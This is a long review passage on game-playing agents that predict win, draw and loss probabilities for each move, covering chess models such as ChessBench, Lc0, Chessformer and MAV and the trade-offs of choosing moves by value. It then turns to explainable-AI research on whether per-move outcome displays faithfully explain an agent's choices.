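### Predicting results between people

Human chess differs from engine chess most in how often games are drawn. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, examined the Lichess games from October 2025 that reached any of 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluates as within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Stockfish's self-play curves predict a draw almost every time from such positions, but the human players drew only 3.8% to 5.5% of the games, with the higher figure for stronger players. The expected scores are still close. White scored about 51.5% in fast games between equally rated players, compared with 50% for Stockfish at an evaluation of zero. Expected scores alone therefore don't reveal the large difference in draw rates.

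Park mainly asked whether some of these positions favour one side in practice. For each position, Park calculated the difference between the actual results and those expected from the players' ratings and the time control. To test whether these differences were more than noise, Park randomly split the player accounts into two groups, kept only games between players in the same group, and checked whether a position's difference in one group predicted its difference in the other. It did, and the same pattern also appeared in games from June 2026.

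The typical tilt was small, about two percentage points of expected score. In 71 positions, it was at least five points, roughly the value of a 50-point rating advantage, and favored the same side in both groups. Some of the sharpest openings, such as the Englund Gambit, had tilts of 8 to 18 points, and a few quiet positions had tilts of 8 to 11. The player on the worse side also tended to think longer. Park does not conclude that the positions themselves cause the difference. Players choose their openings and may have studied the lines they choose. The cause matters less for forecasting human results, because an evaluation of zero leaves out a predictable difference either way.

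The frequency of draws also depends on who is playing and when. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) finds that in classical chess, the slow form of the game, draws become more common as players' average rating rises and less common as the gap between their ratings widens. After the Covid pandemic, the share of draws was 4.27 percentage points higher than before. A model fitted to pre-pandemic games would therefore predict too few draws today, even for players with the same ratings.

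One remedy is to adjust an engine's estimates for a given kind of player. Since version 0.30.0, Lc0 has been able to adjust its network's win, draw and loss probabilities according to the players' Elo ratings. The project's *Releases* page lists uses including more accurate play at a high level and more aggressive play against weaker opponents. The adjustment can raise or lower the estimated chance of a draw, but it does not account for which positions people in particular find difficult, because the network learned from self-play.

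The alternative is to train on human games from the start. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, a model trained this way to predict both moves and results. Its training data included no evaluations of positions, but its estimates correlated with game results about as well as Stockfish's did. Correlation is a limited test here because it measures whether better positions get higher estimates, not whether the estimates are right.

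Chessformer, a network design by Monroe and colleagues, has a value output that gives win, draw and loss probabilities. Their meaning depends entirely on the training games. One version learned from games that Lc0 played against itself, searching 600 positions before each move, so its probabilities are a forecast for two copies of that program. The other version, Maia-3, learned from blitz games on Lichess, in which each player has a few minutes, and takes both players' ratings as input. It stores one list of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and represents any real rating as a weighted average of the two. For a player rated 2000, it weights the first list 60% and the second 40%. A user can therefore keep the board fixed, change the ratings and get a forecast for a different pair of people.

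Maia-3 receives no information about the clock. Its training data also leave out every position after a player first drops below 30 seconds, although the results it learns to predict may have been decided in that phase. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, tested how much clock information matters by training two versions of a Chessformer model on the same 1.8 billion positions. One received the time control, both players' remaining time and the pace of recent moves, and the other received zeros in their place. On about 1.5 million positions from May 2026, the version with clock information predicted the result of the game correctly 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the version without it. Dziwniel and Lu attribute much of the difference to games in which both players were short of time.

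Dziwniel and Lu also changed the clock given to the model. Players with less than 5% of their starting time left made serious mistakes on 11.6% of moves. In the same positions, the model made them on 11.4% of moves when given the real clock and on 9.0% when given a comfortable amount of time. A triple for human players therefore depends on the clock as well as on the board and the ratings, and a percentage that suits a game at move 20 may be wrong for the same position with five seconds left.

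## Per-move values in strong chess models

The Oregon State agent plays too weakly to show whether estimating an outcome for every legal move makes an agent play worse. Chess offers a better test because researchers have trained similar networks to return either moves or values and had them play each other. With enough training data, the agents that compare values play better than those that return only a move, but they need far more computation per turn and have trouble finishing games they have almost won.

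### Three training targets

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, released ChessBench, a dataset that covers 10 million games between people on Lichess. They ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on each position and 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which produced values for about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion moves. The move values alone would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years. Each value is a Stockfish evaluation converted into a percentage with the Lichess formula.

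They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on three targets:

| Target | Input | Output | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | A position and one move | Probabilities for 128 value bins | The move with the highest average over the bins |
| State value | A position | Probabilities for 128 value bins | The move that leads to the worst position for the opponent |
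| Behavioural cloning | A position | A probability for every move | The move with the highest probability |

Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy an expert's moves, in this case Stockfish's. The cloning agent runs its network once per turn, while both value agents run theirs once for each legal move, or about 30 times per turn.

To compare the targets, Ruoss and colleagues used a network with 9 million parameters (its adjustable weights) and the labels from one million games:

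| Target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Rank correlation | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioural cloning | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |

A puzzle counts as solved only if the agent finds every move of the solution. The rank correlation compares the agent's ordering of the legal moves with Stockfish's. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The Elo columns come from tournaments between the three agents, with the cloning agent's rating set to zero. A lead of 250 points corresponds to an expected score of about 81%.

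The action-value agent's large lead over the state-value agent in the first Elo column came from extra training labels, not from any advantage in rating moves rather than positions. A million games contain about 55 million positions and 1.6 billion legal moves, so the action-value network had 29 times as many labels. When Ruoss and colleagues retrained all three networks on 40 million labels each, the action-value agent went from 235 points ahead of the state-value agent to 12 points behind, which is within the margin of error. It kept a better rank correlation, probably because its training included the bad moves as well as the good ones.

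With equal numbers of labels, both value agents still beat the cloning agent by about 250 points. The cloning labels also took the most computation to make, since Stockfish had to evaluate every legal move in a position to find the best one. But a cloning label records only that best move. If three moves have values of 70%, 69% and 20%, the first is labeled correct and the other two count as equally wrong. If several moves tie for the best value, the label is an arbitrary choice among them.

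Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training a network on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves, rather than on the best move alone, would largely close the gap, but they did not test this. Their result shows that best-move labels discard useful information, but it does not show that a network which returns only a move must play worse.

The order of the three targets also depends on the amount of data. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a network of similar size and far fewer games. With 100,000 games, the action-value agent was rated 1521, the cloning agent 1467 and the state-value agent 1078. The cloning and state-value networks had the same number of labels, about 6.6 million, so state values needed more data than that to overtake cloning. The action-value agent came first with both 10,000 and 100,000 games, but it had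 about 29 times as many labels.

The rank correlations matter to anyone who reads the whole list of moves. If no moves tied, a correlation of 0.259 would mean that the network puts about 63% of all pairs of moves in the right order, compared with 50% for random ordering. Many of those pairs are moves of nearly equal value, so their order hardly matters. Even so, the difference between tenth and fifteenth place on the list is not very reliable.

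### Choosing by policy or by value

AlphaZero and Lc0 networks return both a policy and a value, so a program can use either one to choose a move. To choose by value, it evaluates the position after each legal move and compares the results. With an Lc0 network, this gives win, draw and loss probabilities for every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues tested the first two networks in the table, and Monroe and colleagues tested the other two. None of the agents searched more than one move ahead.

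| Network | Elo, choosing by policy | Elo, choosing by value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | +215 |
| Lc0, T82 | 2292 | 2418 | +126 |
| Lc0, older convolutional design | 2096 | 2168 | +72 |
| Lc0, Chessformer | 2374 | 2466 | +92 |

Choosing moves by value was stronger every time. The policies in this table learned from richer targets than the cloning agent did. For example, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Lc0's policy learns how often a search examined each move. The gaps are smaller than the 250 points in ChessBench. This fits the suspicion that best-move labels may have weakened the cloning agent, but the networks differ in too many other ways to prove it.

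The difference is clearer in puzzles. The Chessformer network solved 93.5% when it chose moves by policy and 97.2% when it chose by value, cutting its failures by more than half. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) found in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that in 71% of the puzzle positions where this network's policy picked the wrong move, the right move was its second choice. They also analysed six such positions in detail, and in five of them the value output rated the winning move above the policy's choice.

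Rating every legal move takes much more computation than choosing a move by policy. Monroe and colleagues estimate that the Chessformer network needs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per turn to choose by policy and 152 billion to choose by value, assuming 20 legal moves. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, the T82 network took about 4 milliseconds to choose by policy and 117 milliseconds to rate the moves one after another. A person looking at a display would barely notice the delay, but it would slow down a program that has to examine thousands of positions.

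Rating every move does weaken an engine that searches. To make their labels, Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds per position. Stockfish's tournament rating was 2711 when it played this way and 2935 when it could divide the same 1.5 seconds as it normally does. Evaluating every move equally carefully therefore lowered its rating by roughly 224 points, because an ordinary search spends most of its time on promising moves, whereas the labelling method spends as long on a blunder as on the best move.

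### A list of moves from one call

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) presents a language model that gives the values of all the legal moves in one call, instead of running a network once per move. The multi-action-value (MAV) model has 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but it was trained only on games written out as text. Its chess training data contains 54.3 billion move values.

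The input gives the position and the number of moves to list, up to all the legal ones. The model then writes each move followed by one of 64 special symbols, each standing for a range of values, and ends with the move to play. The program makes only one request, but a longer list still takes more computation because a language model produces its output one symbol at a time. The training examples list the moves in random order to discourage the model from basing one move's value on the values before it.

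Schultz and colleagues call these values win probabilities, but they got them by converting Stockfish's evaluations with the Lichess formula, not by counting wins. A value of 60% is therefore a prediction of a converted engine score, not of the share of games that MAV or any other player would win after that move.

For each move, the model assigns a probability to each of the 64 buckets. In one position where White is a pawn down, nearly all the probability for a quiet rook move lies between 40% and 45%. For a bishop sacrifice, which Stockfish ranks as the best move, the probability is spread over low, middle and high values. A program can reduce such a distribution to one number by taking the most likely bucket or the average.

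Choosing the move with the highest most likely value can give a different result from choosing the one with the highest average value. Suppose a sacrifice has a 40% chance of being worth 10%, a 25% chance of being worth 50% and a 35% chance of being worth 90%. Its most likely value is 10%, but its average is 48%. If a quiet alternative is almost certainly worth 42%, an agent using the most likely value plays the quiet move, while an agent using the average plays the sacrifice. MAV was rated 2875 with the most likely bucket and 2923 with the average.

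The largest ChessBench agent, with 270 million parameters, scored 2926 in the same tournament. MAV matched it with one run per turn instead of about 30, but had ten times as many parameters and trained on more than three times as many values. According to both Oregon State papers, scoring every action at once is harder for a network to learn, but this comparison doesn't show whether that holds for listing all the moves together.

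A language model can also get the list of moves wrong. On positions from Lichess puzzles, 99.9% of the moves that MAV listed were legal, and it left out almost none. On randomly generated positions, 99.7% of the moves it listed were legal, and it listed 99.7% of the legal moves. The ChessBench agents avoid such errors because they rely on a separate program to supply the legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues let the action-value network choose from all 1,968 moves that can occur in chess, its top choice was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions. The network was trained only on legal moves, so its values for illegal ones are meaningless. The Oregon State agent has to rule out occupied squares for a similar reason.

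### When every move wins

High values cause a separate problem called saturation, where the values are correct but the agent can't use them to choose a move. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of an evaluation, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such case as 100%. Their highest bin also contains all evaluations above about +13 pawns, because the conversion formula flattens out near the top. In a winning position, many moves can therefore end up in that bin.

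In one game, the 9-million-parameter agent had White against a person rated 2145 and could force checkmate in three moves with a knight check on h6. It gave check on d6 instead, which forces checkmate in five. Both moves belong in the top bin, which doesn't separate faster wins from slower ones. The two extra moves would do no harm if the agent then followed the plan through, but it keeps no record of its earlier moves and may start on a different win each turn. A longer game leaves more chances for a draw or a serious mistake.

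This may be one reason why the largest agent had a Lichess rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. People often resign in hopeless positions, whereas programs tend to play on. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that ratings are hard to compare between the two groups, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

A game can end in a draw by repetition when the same position occurs three times, but the network's input doesn't include earlier positions. The network can therefore give a value of 100% to a move that immediately draws the game. The program checks for such moves and replaces their value with 50%.

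To deal with saturation, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the agent's top five moves when all five have values above 99% and Stockfish confirms that they are winning. Schultz and colleagues wanted their model to work without an engine, so they trained it to add Stockfish's preferred move at the end of its list. Both methods help the agent finish the game, but it then no longer chooses its move from the displayed values alone. The ChessBench agent uses another program to break the tie, and MAV uses a separate output that resembles behavioural cloning.

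According to *UniMaia* (2026), Lc0 networks estimate win, draw and loss probabilities and also how many moves remain in the game, so the search can favour short wins and long losses. The program can use the extra estimate to break ties without changing what the probabilities mean.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) instead reduced the training targets for positions far from the end of the game. If each remaining move took 1% off the value of a win, a win in three moves would be worth 0.97 and a win in five 0.95. The agent would then prefer the faster win, but a reader could not tell whether 0.95 meant a certain win in five moves or a 95% chance of winning. The paper does not establish whether the method improved play.

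A policy can also separate moves that all have the same value. Miłosz and colleagues let the network's outcome triple control how random the choice of move is during self-play. They set the temperature to

T = −(W ln W + L ln L + D ln D)

which is about 1.1 when all three results are equally likely and approaches zero when one is certain. In an endgame where only one of 24 legal moves gave checkmate, the policy assigned that move 68.7% and another check 26.6%. The triple was so one-sided that T fell to 0.008, and at that temperature the program plays the checkmate practically every time. The method relies on the policy's first choice being right, which is usually but not always true in decided positions.

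### How search changes the numbers

Without search, a value-based agent plays the move with the highest value, apart from tie-breaks. Search weakens that link. In the Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaZero, Lc0 and Braun's program use, the network's first estimates mainly guide where the program looks. In position s, each new line of search begins with the move a that has the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

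P(s, a) is the policy's probability for move a, N(s) is the number of lines examined from s so far, and N(s, a) is the number of those lines that began with a. Braun sets the constant c to 1.5. Q(s, a) is the average of the network's estimates for the positions reached through a. Lc0 and Braun's program both express these estimates as win minus loss, as the Oregon State agent does.

Suppose the program has examined 400 lines. Move A has a policy probability of 60%, 300 lines and an average score of +0.10. Move B has a probability of 5%, 20 lines and an average of +0.30. The formula gives 0.16 for A and 0.37 for B, so the program examines a line starting with B next. But if it had to move now, it might well play A, even though a viewer who saw only the averages would expect B. Schultz and colleagues play the move with the most lines and use the values only to break ties.

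A program that searches therefore has at least three numbers for a move: the network's first estimate, the average after search, and the number of lines in that average. The first two can differ a great deal. In one example from Schultz and colleagues, MAV first valued a move to d6 highest, but a search that looked one move further ahead found that only a capture on g6 won.

The averages are also less reliable for moves that the program rejects early. Braun's program gives an unexamined move a placeholder value somewhat below that of the current position. A table of all legal moves could therefore mix values based on thousands of positions with values based on none. When Schultz and colleagues add tree search to MAV, they give 95% of the starting probability to the five moves with the highest first estimates and spread the remaining 5% evenly over all legal moves. With 30 legal moves, a winning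 move that MAV ranks sixth starts with less than 0.2%.

Search usually makes a program much stronger, as the next table shows. The ratings come from different tournaments, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search | Lines or positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, by value | 1992 | 2470 | 400 |
| Lc0 T82, by value | 2418 | 2858 | 400 |
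| MAV | 2923 | 3209 | 2,000 |
| Braun's network, by policy | 1658 | 3251 | 100,000 |
| Cloning network of Ye and colleagues | 1467 | 1469 | 100 |

The last row is an exception because Ye and colleagues combined their cloning network with their state-value network, the weakest of their three agents. Search averages the estimates it receives, so examining more positions doesn't help much if those estimates are poor. Search can also be slow with a large network. MAV took about 12 minutes per move to reach 3209.

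### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Programs that search remain the strongest. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Lc0 on April 19, 2026. However, Monroe and colleagues report that Lc0, with a Chessformer network, won three Top Chess Engine Championship tournaments in which Stockfish competed, including one cup.

In tests by Monroe and colleagues, the strongest agent that doesn't search was the Chessformer network when it chose by estimating win, loss and draw probabilities for every legal move. It was rated 2466, which is 167 points above the largest ChessBench agent on the same scale, and used about a third of the computation. Chessformer's policy, which doesn't estimate outcomes, was also rated 75 points higher than that agent and used less than a fiftieth of its computation. The design of the network and its training data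 therefore matter at least as much as whether it compares values.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the Chessformer policy through self-play without search. Their best version gained about 17 rating points, much less than the 92 the same network gains by comparing values. A version they fine-tuned directly on puzzle solutions solved 96.8% of puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its rating fell by 258 points. Puzzle accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for games when comparing agents, and ChessBench's tournament results are better evidence of playing strength than its puzzle scores.

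Miłosz and colleagues also object to calling such agents grandmasters, as Ruoss and colleagues do with their largest model. The label is based on fast online games, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments.

Some newer models put less emphasis on values for individual moves. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes ChessLFM, a small language model that predicts its chance of winning before it names a move. This gives one estimate for the position and doesn't show how the legal moves compare. With a shallow search, ChessLFM reaches a rating of about 2000.

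In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to an Lc0 network to create QUEEN, which explains its moves in prose. QUEEN gives a best move, the line of play it expects, three promising moves and an evaluation of the position, but not a value for every legal move. They estimate its Lichess rating at 2697, compared with 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol, based on 32 games per model. QUEEN plays worse than the Lc0 network inside it.

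QUEEN's explanations are less accurate than its moves. In ordinary positions, its first move avoided a mistake 97.1% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the explanations from 1 to 5. QUEEN averaged 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for its use of chess concepts, a grade that also penalised invented details. GPT-5.6-Sol gave its own explanations 3.61 for concepts, although it plays much worse chess.

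## Why per-move outcomes make an agent easier to inspect

The case for outcome-predicting agents rests on three claims: the agent chooses its move from the displayed probabilities by a known rule, the probabilities refer to results a person understands, and they cover the rejected moves as well as the one played. A function that maps the board directly to a move has none of these properties. If all three claims hold, the display is a faithful explanation of the last step of the decision, meaning it reports what determined the choice. It doesn't explain how the network computed the probabilities from the board.

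One way to test whether a display is faithful is to change a number in it, run the rest of the program and see whether the choice changes. In the earlier example, moves A, B and C had scores of +0.10, +0.15 and 0, and the Oregon State rule gave A a 33% chance of being played. Raising A's score to +0.50 raises that chance to 96%. If the program computed the number only for display, changing it would not affect the move.

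### Questions the numbers answer

People often want explanations that compare what happened with something that didn't. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining reinforcement learning, uses the example of a building that caught fire. Someone who asks why usually wants to know why it burned when other buildings nearby did not. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, a good answer must cite a difference between the two cases. Oxygen helped the building burn, but it doesn't answer the question because the other buildings had oxygen too.

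"Why this move and not that one?" is the same kind of question. In the tic-tac-toe game at the start, O's pieces stand on the same squares whichever move X makes, so pointing at them doesn't explain why bottom left is better than middle left. The outcome triples do differ between the two moves. Bottom left scores 0.67 higher, with 0.50 coming from fewer losses and 0.17 from more wins, so a reader can conclude that it is better mainly because it makes losing less likely.

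The scores also show whether a choice was close. Koujalgi and colleagues compare two decisions from their experiment:

| | Best square | Second-best square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 0.2118 | 0.2009 | 0.0109 |
| Another decision | 0.2438 | 0.2011 | 0.0427 |

A person who predicted the second-best square would be off by one rank in both rows, but the difference in score is about four times as large in the lower row. An agent choosing between only the top two squares, using the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.1, would pick the higher-scoring one 53% of the time in the upper row and 61% in the lower. Both decisions were close, since even the larger difference is only two percentage points of expected score. But similar estimates don't show that the squares are equally good, because the network's errors can be far larger than 0.01. In the recorded game, it gave a move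 that won immediately a 62% chance of winning.

Loss probabilities help a reader check whether the estimates reflect a threat. If O is about to complete a line, blocking it should have a much lower chance of losing than ignoring it. In the tic-tac-toe example, the block has an 8% chance of losing and the other moves have 50% to 67%. The difference between moves is more informative than the percentages themselves, because an agent trained on random games understates every threat.

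This check can also distinguish mistakes caused by bad evaluation from those caused by chance, which is impossible from the moves alone. The Oregon State agent sometimes passes over its highest-scoring move by chance, so it can miss a block even when it scored that block highest. A participant in the study by Dodge and colleagues noted that one agent "had very low scores for obvious defensive moves that it missed", which points to bad evaluation.

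A chart of the scores over a whole game shows when the agent's estimates changed. If the estimates were correct for the way both sides play, they would not tend to drift up or down, because each estimate would equal the average of the possible estimates after the next move. A sharp drop therefore means that something unlikely happened or that the earlier estimate was too high. One participant in Dodge and colleagues' study saw an agent's scores become "appropriately pessimistic" after the agent had missed defensive moves. Another noticed that a winning move didn't have the maximum score. These remarks show that people can use such a display to find these kinds of faults, but don't show how often they do.

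### Preferences, points and probabilities

Most game-playing neural networks return more than a single move. The behavioural cloning network in ChessBench, for example, computes a probability for every move, and anyone with access to the network could display the whole list. A fair comparison is therefore often between a list of preferences and a list of expected results.

| Question | Move only | Move probabilities | Score for each move | Outcome triple for each move |
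|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which move came second? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How close was the choice? | No | In preference | In expected result | In expected result |
| Does the agent expect to do badly whatever it plays? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would a rejected move risk a loss or lead to a draw? | No | No | No | Yes |

Move probabilities are enough to predict an agent's next move, but they are much less useful for finding out why the agent prefers it. If a policy gives move A 90% and move B 10%, we learn only that the network favours A. The probabilities would be the same whether A wins and B draws, or A draws and B loses.

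*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates three things an explanation can be about: an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. Move probabilities describe behaviour, while win, loss and draw probabilities are predictions. An outcome-predicting agent chooses its moves using these predictions, so displaying them helps to explain both its predictions and its behaviour. The display doesn't show what the outcomes will be, since the predictions may be wrong.

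Win, loss and draw probabilities are easier to interpret than game points. Koujalgi and colleagues also analysed data from Four Towers, a game in which an agent controls a tank and attacks one of four areas. In one decision, the expected scores for the four attacks were 31, −28, −284 and −313 points. The best attack leads by 59 points, but a reader has to know the game's scoring system to judge whether that is a lot. Most people already understand winning, losing and drawing, although to interpret a percentage they still need to know who is assumed to be playing.

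### When the numbers don't settle the choice

A known rule for choosing moves can include chance. If the Oregon State agent plays A instead of B in the three-move example, it does so because random sampling selected A, even though B had the higher score. Showing each move's score alongside its probability of being played would make this clear.

Search and the tie-breaks in ChessBench cause a more serious problem because they make the final choice depend on more than the displayed values. A faithful display would have to include the extra information. The user also has to know the rule the program uses to choose a move, because a list of win probabilities alone doesn't show whether they determine the choice.

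### Explanations from outside the agent

Post-hoc methods can explain agents that provide no estimates of their own. Koujalgi and colleagues describe LIME, which alters an input many times, records how the output changes and sometimes fits a simpler model to the results. They object that such methods must be rerun for every decision, and that a second model fitted to the original model's inputs and outputs doesn't show the original model's internal workings. They therefore consider these methods useful for understanding a model but poorly suited to debugging it.

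Some outside methods don't use a second model, so the objection about a second model doesn't apply to them. Suppose a move-only agent takes the bottom-left square in the tic-tac-toe example. If an experimenter removes O's piece from the centre and the agent then plays elsewhere, the piece affected its choice. An outcome triple doesn't contain this information about the board.

An outside program could produce outcome triples for a move-only agent. It would make each legal move, let copies of the agent finish the game many times and count the results. The counts might predict the agent's real games better than the Oregon State triples do, because they would come from the agent's own play rather than random play. But they would only show what tends to happen after each move. They would not explain why the agent preferred one of them, because the agent would not have used the counts to choose.

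### Chances of success for a robot's actions

Many tasks lack the natural final results that games have. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the heading "expected outcomes" for methods that explain an action by the results the agent predicts. In *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues use the probability of completing the task, so a robot could explain that one action gives it an 85% chance of success and another 38%. They argue that an action value such as −0.181 means nothing to a person without technical training, even if it is the highest available.

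They propose three ways to obtain the probability. The simplest stores the robot's past actions and calculates how often each action in each state was part of a successful attempt. This needs a great deal of memory. Another method learns the probability in a separate table, using

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. Cruz and colleagues say the robot chooses its actions from its ordinary action values and uses this table only for explanations. Changing the table would therefore not change what the robot does.

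The success probabilities shown in the table can also rank options differently from the values the agent uses to choose. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching its goal, and each step multiplies the value of that point by 0.9. A two-step route that succeeds 80% of the time is worth 0.65, and a six-step route that succeeds 95% of the time is worth 0.50. The robot takes the short route because it is faster, but the table shows only that the long route is more likely to succeed, which is correct but doesn't explain the choice.

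The third method avoids most disagreements by calculating the probability from the action value Q:

P = (1 − σ)(½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1)

R is the reward for success and σ measures randomness in the environment. The program changes results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Apart from these cut-offs, the action with the highest value also gets the highest probability.

The result also depends on how many steps remain, so it isn't necessarily a probability of success. The formula treats Q as the final reward reduced by 10% for each remaining step, so in a predictable environment each extra step lowers the displayed chance by about 2.3 percentage points. A robot ten steps from the goal would show 77% even if it never failed. Cruz and colleagues chose the curve to match the results of their other two methods, and it did so in a navigation task with six rooms. They also applied it to a robot arm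 that sorts objects, where storing every past action wasn't feasible. The arm's explanations could give a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left. These figures are converted action values, and the experiment didn't compare them with how often the arm succeeded.

### Outcomes learned alongside the values

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that an agent's action value alone isn't enough to work out which future states contribute to it. In their example, an agent can choose between two routes, each worth 2 points. Both first steps have a value of 2, so a reader can't tell from the values which route the agent expects to follow. Reducing a move's win, loss and draw probabilities to a single score loses information in the same way.

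Yau and colleagues conclude that no post-hoc method can produce such explanations. The example supports a narrower claim, that nobody can recover the expected future from the values alone. With a simulator, a researcher can run a trained agent forward from each action and record where it goes, as Yau and colleagues do for comparison. These simulations show how the agent behaves now, which may differ from what it learned to expect during training.

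Their solution is to learn a second table during training, called a belief map. For each state and action, the map H records how often the agent expects to visit every other state and take each action there. If both tables start at zero and receive matching updates, then

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a; s′, a′) · R(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′, and R is the reward for each pair. The expected visits, multiplied by their rewards, always add up to the value that determines the choice. Cruz and colleagues' separate table has no such guarantee.

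An outcome triple, which gives a move's probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, is like a very small belief map that covers only the end of the game. With the usual rewards of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the move's score is the sum of the rewards weighted by their probabilities. The Oregon State agent computes its score from the triple, so the two can't diverge.

In blackjack, Yau and colleagues gave the map separate entries for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. One agent, trained on a small, fixed set of past experience, stopped taking cards too early. Its map for a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5 showed that this was because the agent overestimated the chance of going bust after taking a card. The action value would have shown only that the agent rated taking a card poorly.

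They also subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one. In a taxi-driving task, this showed two different routes that were equally good. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was.

The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, where a separate network learns the map and may not match the values exactly. A full map is also impractical for large games. The 36 squares of a 9-4-4 board allow up to 3^36 arrangements, or about 1.5 × 10^17, although many can't occur in play. Yau and colleagues suggest recording human concepts instead of individual states, so that the explanation for a chess program's move could be that it will lead to a pinned knight.

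Neither an outcome triple nor a belief map shows when a result is likely to occur. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) estimate the expected outcome separately for each future time step. They can also do this for rejected actions, and they compare the series for two actions to explain why the agent chose one over the other. In a board game, such a display could distinguish a certain win in three moves from a certain win in fifteen, which have the same outcome triple. However, the explanation is much longer because it includes a series of numbers for every move.

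### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, questions whether AI should give people recommendations at all. He describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster, and that even answers to "why A and not B?" try to persuade, because they only defend the machine's choice. His alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against every option and lets the person decide.

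A table of win, loss and draw probabilities meets some of Miller's demands. It shows the chosen move's chance of losing and the rejected moves' chances of winning, and it lets a reader compare two moves that the agent didn't choose. But it doesn't show the evidence behind a figure such as a 40% chance of losing. In Miller's sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the user selects a possible disease and sees which features of the lesion support it and which count against it. A similar tool for a board game would show the open line that makes a move dangerous.

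Miller also warns that probabilities can make people fixate on the most likely option, much as a recommendation does. He suggests highlighting a set of plausible options and perhaps withholding the probabilities. That may help a chess player find a good move, but someone inspecting the agent needs the probabilities to see which move it prefers and by how much. Miller proposes evaluative AI for human decisions and accepts that other tasks, such as verifying a system, may call for other kinds of explanation.

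Experiments have given his proposal mixed support. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when given evidence for and against hypotheses than when given recommendations. They relied less on the AI overall, but ignored good advice slightly more often. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Those who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation.

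The recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before reporting a theme, which Benk and Miller measured as a threshold. Compared with a group that had no AI help, the threshold was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.21 lower when people could also explore alternatives. The second design is the closest to an agent that shows its choice alongside every other move, so access to alternatives may not cancel the influence of a visible favourite. With exploration alone, the threshold was 0.09 lower, which was not statistically significant. This differs from the result for recommendations alone by only 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the evidence that leaving out the recommendation helps is weaker than the evidence that including one has an effect.

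*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) ranks all the options, which brings the proposal closer to a table of moves. In its medical example, symptoms support or oppose diagnoses, which in turn support or oppose treatments. Each item and link has a weight, and the program combines these weights into a strength for each treatment, giving 0.40 for antiviral drugs, 0.40 for antibiotics and 0.31 for a bronchodilator. A doctor who thinks the program overrates a symptom can lower its weight and see how the ranking changes. A person who disagrees with a 62% chance of winning can't correct it this way, because the number comes without reasons to adjust.

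Yin and colleagues also want rankings to be robust, so that small changes in the evidence don't cause large reversals, but they say it is unclear whether existing methods achieve this. Move scores raise the same concern. In the closer of Koujalgi and colleagues' two decisions, an error of 0.011 in one score could swap the ranks of the top two squares.

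## User studies of per-move outcome displays

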